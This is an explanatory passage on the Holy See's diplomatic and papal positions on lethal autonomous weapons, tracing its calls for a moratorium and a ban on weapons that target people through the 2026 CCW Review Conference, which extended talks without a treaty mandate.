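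In that message he asked for human oversight of weapons but not for a ban on autonomous ones. The binding treaty he proposed would regulate AI "in its many forms", a far wider subject than weapons. His diplomats took up this aim too. Caccia cited the passage in April 2025, and on 6 May the Holy See (2025) told a UN meeting on AI that the international community had a responsibility to regulate AI's many forms.

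Francis went further at the G7 summit in Italy on 14 June 2024, where he asked the leaders to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use" (Francis, 2024, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*). Just before this, he had said that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either fixed criteria or statistical inference, while a person can also decide, which takes practical evaluation and wisdom.

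His longest example was a program that some judges use to help them decide on home confinement. It predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, and may use data on ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis objected that a machine cannot take into account that people develop and can surprise us, and that such a program sometimes makes the final decision in practice. The same could happen when an officer has a few seconds to approve each target that software proposes. The officer formally makes the decision, but may only be accepting the software's choice.

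Francis concluded that no machine "should ever choose to take the life of a human being". On his own definitions, this rules out even a technical choice to kill, whatever a person decided beforehand. The distinction therefore does not help the critic in the ambulance example, who could say that the officer decided at launch and the drone merely chose a truck. Francis may not have meant "choose" so strictly, since he also asked for "proper human control over the choices" of AI programs, which assumes that machines will go on making some.

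Balestrero presented the distinction to the expert group ten weeks later. He combined Francis's definition of a decision with a remark from much later in the speech, that an ethical decision considers values and duties as well as outcomes. This made the argument easier for governments to use, because Francis had also said that people decide "in their hearts", which is hard to put into a treaty. Leo XIV kept the emphasis on decisions in *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), he wrote there that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes".

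The diplomats therefore took the terms "choice" and "decision" from the Pope, but part of the idea behind them had already appeared in the Geneva mission's 2015 paper. Francis explained decision-making with *phronesis*, the Greek word for practical wisdom, and the 2015 paper had referred to the same virtue by its Latin-derived name, "prudence".

### How the diplomats' words entered Church teaching

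Another of Francis's arguments started with the diplomats. In his peace message he wrote that the human capacity for moral judgment is "more than a complex collection of algorithms". Its history runs through six texts:

- **May 2014:** Tomasi told the CCW meeting that this capacity is "more than simply a collection of algorithms", in the speech published by Vatican Radio.
- **August 2021:** the Geneva mission used the phrase "more than a complex collection of algorithms", as Catholic News Agency reported.
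- **December 2023:** Francis repeated the 2021 phrase word for word in his message.
- **August 2024:** Balestrero made the same point to the expert group, and his footnote cited the Holy See's 2021 paper instead of the Pope.
- **January 2025:** two Vatican departments quoted Francis on the "unique human capacity for moral judgment" in the doctrinal note *Antiqua et nova*.
- **September 2025:** Gallagher used those words in the Security Council and cited *Antiqua et nova* for them.

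The phrase "adequate, meaningful and consistent" has a similar history. Putzer used it to describe human supervision in 2021, and Gallagher used it for human oversight in September 2023. Francis included it in his message that December. The New York mission then quoted Francis's wording in the Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024).

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), issued by the two Vatican departments, also cites that New York statement directly in a footnote. A diplomat who quotes Church teaching on autonomous weapons may therefore be quoting his own service's wording. The teaching still has the Pope's approval, but the many documents that repeat the argument do not support it independently of one another.

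In its six paragraphs on war, *Antiqua et nova* argues that autonomous weapons make war "more viable", which conflicts with the principle that war must be a last resort. It describes the move from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction as "a small step". It does not explain this step, which is not obviously small, although large numbers of cheap drones might be one way to take it. It adds that misuse by malicious people is the more pressing danger.

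The departments want the "highest levels of ethical scrutiny" for military AI, but they do not reject all of it. They also leave out "ultimately" when they report Francis's G7 appeal, which makes the ban sound more immediate than he did.

Neither the two texts by Francis nor these paragraphs mention a moratorium. The Holy See had already asked for one at the 2021 Review Conference, so on this point its diplomats went further than the papal texts they quoted.

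### Pacho at the Conference on Disarmament

In February 2026 Msgr. Daniel Pacho, the Vatican's under-secretary for multilateral affairs, repeated the demand at the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent body in Geneva that includes all the nuclear powers. According to Crux (2026), he said that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, moral judgment and "the burden of responsibility" disappear, so the threshold for conflict falls. He wanted states to establish a moratorium immediately.

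Pacho also said the conference had been "held hostage to a stalemate" for years and had lost its purpose, which was to negotiate disarmament treaties. His account suggests that it was unlikely to produce a moratorium.

In January, by contrast, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had circulated a strategy for speeding up military AI, and he told the armed services to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into their planning.

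### The proposed AI organisation

The Holy See had proposed an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence in its 2021 paper for the Review Conference. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales quotes the organisation's purpose as helping states share scientific and technical knowledge as fully as possible for peaceful ends and promoting the common good. Gallagher described it in almost the same words in 2023.

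The paper's phrase "fullest possible exchange" also appears in Article IV of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises such an exchange of equipment and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In return for access to civilian technology, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Holy See's description of its proposed AI organisation includes the exchange but no inspections.

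This omission matters because much AI has both civilian and military uses. Software that recognises tractors in satellite images can be retrained to recognise tanks, so an organisation that spread such knowledge freely might help more states to build autonomous weapons. The Holy See has also not specified who could join, who would pay, or whether the organisation would help to enforce a weapons treaty. It has not explained whether private companies, which build most of the leading AI systems, would have to share anything.

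The proposal seems to have become less of a priority after 2023. Balestrero did not mention it to the expert group in August 2024, and Gallagher left it out of his Security Council speech a year later. In his peace message, Francis wrote that international organisations could help states reach and apply agreements on AI, but he did not propose a new organisation.

### Few statements at the Human Rights Council

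None of Balestrero's statements to the Human Rights Council since 2023 appears to be devoted to AI. He spoke in the council's general debate on 11 September 2024, sixteen days after his August speech on autonomous weapons. *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero* (Balestrero, 2024) opens with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. However, he told EWTN News in a 2025 interview, published by the National Catholic Register, that his mission deals with AI in human rights, among other fields.

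He spoke about AI at other meetings in Geneva. In April 2025 Balestrero (2025) told the UN's commission on science and technology that technology could not solve every problem, and he complained of slow progress in connecting the poorest countries to the internet. That July he read out a message on behalf of Leo XIV at the AI for Good summit, as Vatican City State (2025) reports. It called for respect for human and social values in the development of AI.

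The Human Rights Council could matter for autonomous weapons because human rights law also applies to police and border guards in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict does not. A CCW protocol on weapons in war might not cover an armed police drone that selects its own targets.

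## March to December 2026: an encyclical, a new envoy and the Geneva weapons conference

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, which gave the Holy See's diplomats their most authoritative papal text on AI in war. In November they used it in a working paper for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. They again asked for a moratorium and a treaty, and now also wanted a specific ban on weapons that target people. The parties gave the expert group two more years to write a text, but did not open treaty negotiations or decide whether the text would be legally binding.

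### What Leo XIV asks of armies that use AI

In December 2025, before the encyclical, Leo warned that political and military leaders were tending to evade responsibility as they delegated more decisions about life and death to machines (Payne, 2026, *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*).

In the encyclical he asked for responsibility to be "clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for a concrete decision, according to Human Rights Watch. This covers more people than the Geneva mission's 2015 position, which placed final responsibility on the authority that put the machine into action. In the ambulance example, those responsible would include the engineers who trained the truck detector, the commander who accepted some civilian harm and the officer who launched the drone.

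A long chain can weaken responsibility, because each person can blame the next. But if the army records in advance that the engineers answer for the detector's error rate and the commander for the limit on harm, investigators can trace a wrongful death to a particular failure. This is harder with a weapon that learns after launch, which might do something nobody in the chain could have foreseen, even if everyone did their job properly. This is Sparrow's problem again. Leo's rule against delegating lethal decisions to "opaque" processes would probably exclude such a weapon.

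Leo also wants human control of lethal force to be "self-aware", meaning that the person in control has to understand what they are deciding and that the decision is theirs. Suppose that software proposes a target every minute and an officer approves nearly all of them. Her record of approvals would look the same whether the software was very good or she had stopped checking. An army could test whether she is checking by mixing false targets into a training exercise and counting how many she rejects.

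The third demand is for shared international limits. Leo expresses this by saying that AI must be "disarmed". PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026) explains disarming a technology as accepting that states should hold back, or jointly limit, technical possibilities that threaten human dignity and peace.

### Can the diplomats still use the law of war?

Leo also questioned whether the Church's centuries-old just war framework is still valid in modern warfare, according to *Encyclical*, a Catholic News Service report on the US bishops' website. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's human development department, put it more strongly. National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* reports that he told EWTN News the Pope reaffirms the right to self-defence but that it remains "impossible to justify a war".

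The diplomats meanwhile kept arguing from humanitarian law, which regulates how people fight wars. The two positions are mostly compatible, because someone who thinks that no war is justified can still want both armies to spare hospitals. Just war theory traditionally covers both whether a state may go to war and how its soldiers may then fight, while humanitarian law covers only the fighting and binds an aggressor and a defender equally.

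The moral argument against autonomous weapons is harder to reconcile with Czerny's reading. It assumes that killing in war can be right if someone makes a moral judgment about it. If only self-defence can be right, a soldier in an invading army cannot make a killing right by thinking carefully first, so the assumption needs to be limited to defenders. *Antiqua et nova* had also objected to weapons that make war more viable, on the just war principle that war must be a last resort. That objection still holds without just war theory, because anyone who thinks war unjustifiable has even more reason to oppose whatever makes it easier.

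The critics also have a good case on self-defence. A small country under invasion might run short of soldiers, and autonomous drones might be its best defence, especially if the enemy jams the radio links to its piloted ones. In Leo's view, even this country may not let a machine decide to kill. The treaty on chemical weapons is a precedent for such a rule, since it forbids its parties to use them even in self-defence. But states accepted that treaty partly because most armies had found chemical weapons of limited use, and they may not think the same of autonomous drones.

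### Civilian AI and nuclear weapons

The Holy See also spoke about AI outside the weapons talks. On 7 July, Balestrero addressed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum on civilian AI. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, discussed AI at the UN in September.

By October El-Kassis had taken over the New York mission. That month the Holy See warned about the growth and modernisation of nuclear arsenals and about the risks of AI, according to *Vatican calls for nuclear disarmament, warns of AI risks* (Dhawa, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency. Gallagher had similarly connected the two issues in the Security Council a year earlier.

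The Holy See wants a person to make any decision to kill with conventional weapons, but it does not want anyone to decide to use a nuclear weapon. On 1 May 2026 the Holy See Mission (2026) called on every state to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons and said that disarmament should replace deterrence. In its view, keeping AI out of nuclear command could therefore only be a temporary safeguard.

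### The working paper of November 2026

Pressure for a treaty grew before the Review Conference. In August Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called the conference "the clearest path available" to treaty negotiations. They warned that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes their statement and reports that on 30 October Leo urged the states meeting in Geneva to move towards a ban.

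The Holy See contributed working paper CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, dated 19 November, the fourth of the conference's five scheduled days. If delegations first saw it that day, it came too late to influence much of the negotiation. According to Catholic Culture, the paper has an introduction and three sections, on what human dignity requires of autonomous weapons, why people must stay in effective and "self-aware" control of them, and what states should do next.

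The Holy See started from the expert group's final report of 3 September and argued that states should now turn what they had learned into concrete rules. Its main argument was still moral. According to InfoVaticana, it wrote that distinction and proportionality call for human virtues that no machine can exercise, which develops the mission's 2015 argument about prudence. In a passage quoted by PCh24.pl, the encyclical argues more generally that moral judgment requires conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person, so nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems.

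The Holy See also gave more attention than in its early papers to humans who are formally in charge. It warned that people who rely too heavily on automated assessments may lose their independent judgment, even when the rules require them to supervise, and that speed and efficiency must not be the overriding criteria for irreversible decisions. An army could follow a rule that a human must approve each strike and still have people approving strikes without independent judgment.

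One practical warning was that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause fighting to escalate faster than anyone could stop it. Suppose two navies each post autonomous boats along a disputed line, with orders to return fire. One boat mistakes a flare for a shot and fires at a boat on the other side. That boat fires back, others join in, and dozens are fighting before an officer has read the first report. More accurate weapons would make the first mistake rarer, but they would not slow the escalation, because every other boat was following its instructions.

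This danger exists even if the boats carry no crew and aim only at each other. It therefore supports a moratorium on all autonomous weapons, or at least limits on how fast they may respond, more than it supports a ban on those that target people.

Payne also reports an argument that peacekeeping and reconstruction after a war depend partly on how the two sides fought it. This is plausible, since people may find it harder to make peace with an enemy who killed their relatives carelessly. But the argument also applies to careless killing by soldiers, so the Holy See would need to show that killing by machines causes more bitterness.

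The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an AI organisation. InfoVaticana describes a body that would supervise the development of these systems, whereas the 2021 version was mainly about sharing knowledge.

### A ban on weapons that target people

In the paper, the Holy See repeated its call for a moratorium on developing and using all LAWS. It also asked for a "clear and specific prohibition" on LAWS that "target human beings" and on those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". InfoVaticana reports that a binding treaty would prohibit both groups and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

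The Holy See had asked in New York in October 2023 for a ban on systems without human control or oversight, and the Holy See Mission (2025) later supported a ban on LAWS in general. Balestrero had accepted in August 2024 that states might prohibit some systems and restrict others, and the new paper says which ones they should prohibit. The table shows how the 2023 and 2026 wordings apply to three weapons.

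| Weapon | October 2023 wording | November 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches | allowed | allowed, but regulated |
| Radar-hunting drone that nobody supervises after launch | banned, unless the crew's choices before launch count as control | banned only if its use can be expected to kill people |
| Drone that attacks anyone carrying a rifle while an operator watches and can abort | allowed | banned |

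The new wording is stricter about people and more lenient about equipment, and it follows more directly from the argument about dignity. To attack people by itself, a drone has to match them to a profile, such as the shape of a rifle, a way of walking or a face in a database, even if an operator can abort the attack. This is very close to what Jurkovič meant in 2017 when he said that a machine sees a person as a set of numbers.

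The third row depends on how LAWS are defined. If the operator's supervision counts as meaningful human control, the rifle-seeking drone is not a LAWS under Caccia's October 2025 description, and the new ban does not apply to it.

Truck-hunting drones like the one in the ambulance example are also difficult to classify, because the vehicles they search for have drivers. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, anticipated this problem when he asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The Holy See's second group may be meant to deal with the same problem, but a driver killed when a drone deliberately hits his truck is hard to describe as an accidental casualty.

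Taken literally, the ban on weapons that can be expected to cause accidental casualties goes well beyond current law. The rule of proportionality permits some civilian deaths, but the Holy See's wording has no such exception. The wording also does not mention civilians, so it could cover the accidental death of a soldier.

Much would depend on the word "expected". If a drone kills a bystander once in every fifty launches, an officer would expect no bystander to die on any one launch, but an army that launched five hundred would expect about ten deaths. The drone is probably legal if the test applies to each launch, but if it applies to the weapon's whole period of service, the drone is illegal, and so is nearly every other autonomous weapon that armies use on land. Türk's second proposed ban would avoid this calculation, because it covers systems that people cannot adequately understand,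 predict or control.

### Is the existing law enough?

States at the conference disagreed over whether humanitarian law already regulates these weapons adequately. According to Jurist, a legal news service, Russia argued that it does and raised procedural objections. Russia also relied on a 2024 working paper in which it had said that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions.

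The United States had made the humanitarian part of this case in a 2018 working paper for the expert group, arguing that autonomous functions can reduce harm to civilians: a munition can disable itself if it finds no target, software can warn commanders that civilians are nearby, and automatic guidance can make strikes more accurate. If that is right, a broad ban might lead to more civilian deaths. The objectors can add that the law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a state already breaks it by sending out a drone that cannot tell soldiers from farmers.

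The Holy See replied that distinction and proportionality require human virtues. If the existing rules therefore require a human judgment about each attack, weapons that attack without one are already illegal, and Russia could argue that this shows no new treaty is needed. The Holy See still has a reason to want a treaty, because many states do not read the existing rules that way and a treaty could settle the matter.

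A better reply is that states used the CCW to ban blinding lasers in 1995, even though general law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They did so because the general rule left each government to decide for itself whether a particular laser broke it. All the CCW's protocols on particular weapons rest on the idea that general rules sometimes need specific ones beside them. This does not prove that autonomous weapons need a protocol, but it makes "existing law applies" a weak reason for refusing to discuss one.

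The American point about accuracy is harder for the Holy See to answer. The Holy See's proposed ban would allow many of the examples, since a munition that disables itself does not select people as targets, but it would prohibit a weapon that picks out enemy soldiers more reliably than human gunners do.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A preparatory committee led by the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni met from 7 to 9 September to set the conference's agenda and priorities, according to *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2026), by Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. Before the conference began on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating a binding CCW protocol on autonomous weapons.

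Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. If all of them were parties to the CCW, they made up about three-quarters of its 128 members. According to Edwards, the group also counts 130 supporters worldwide and about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel. These figures come from a campaign group, but the Associated Press also wrote of "many countries" seeking binding rules.

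That majority would easily have won a vote, but the CCW decides by consensus. The talks ended a day late, on Saturday 21 November, with a compromise. The expert group will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group has finished drafting.

"Negotiate" would have suggested that states had agreed to make a treaty and were settling its terms, whereas a group can "elaborate" a text that ends up as voluntary guidance. The compromise goes a little further than the group's previous mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts now have to write the instrument itself, but its nature is still undecided.

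Jurist reports that Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. The Red Cross committee regretted that the parties had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

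The criticism seems fair about the timing. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of 2026, had wanted a treaty by then. Work on a text will now last until 2028 at the earliest, and governments usually need more time to ratify a protocol. The opponents can also object again when the group approves its text and when the parties decide on its legal status.

### Where the Holy See stood among the states

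The Holy See could have joined the seven states that proposed negotiations, but it put its case in a separate paper. This let it ask for a moratorium and quote an encyclical without getting other governments to agree to either. A joint proposal would have attached its name to a specific mandate that the parties had to accept or reject.

Like the seven, the Holy See wanted a binding instrument. It also singled out weapons that target people, as did Türk, and Guterres and Spoljaric in their appeal. This brought it closer to its secular allies. In 2025 it had called for a ban on all LAWS, which gave states less guidance on which weapons to prohibit first.

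The Holy See also did not block the compromise, although the parties adopted the mandate by consensus and any of them could have formally objected. An objection would have been hard to justify, because the expert group's old mandate was about to expire and a refusal could have ended the only talks on the subject that include both Russia and the United States. The compromise sets no binding limits while the group works, so states can continue to develop and use autonomous weapons under existing law until at least 2028.
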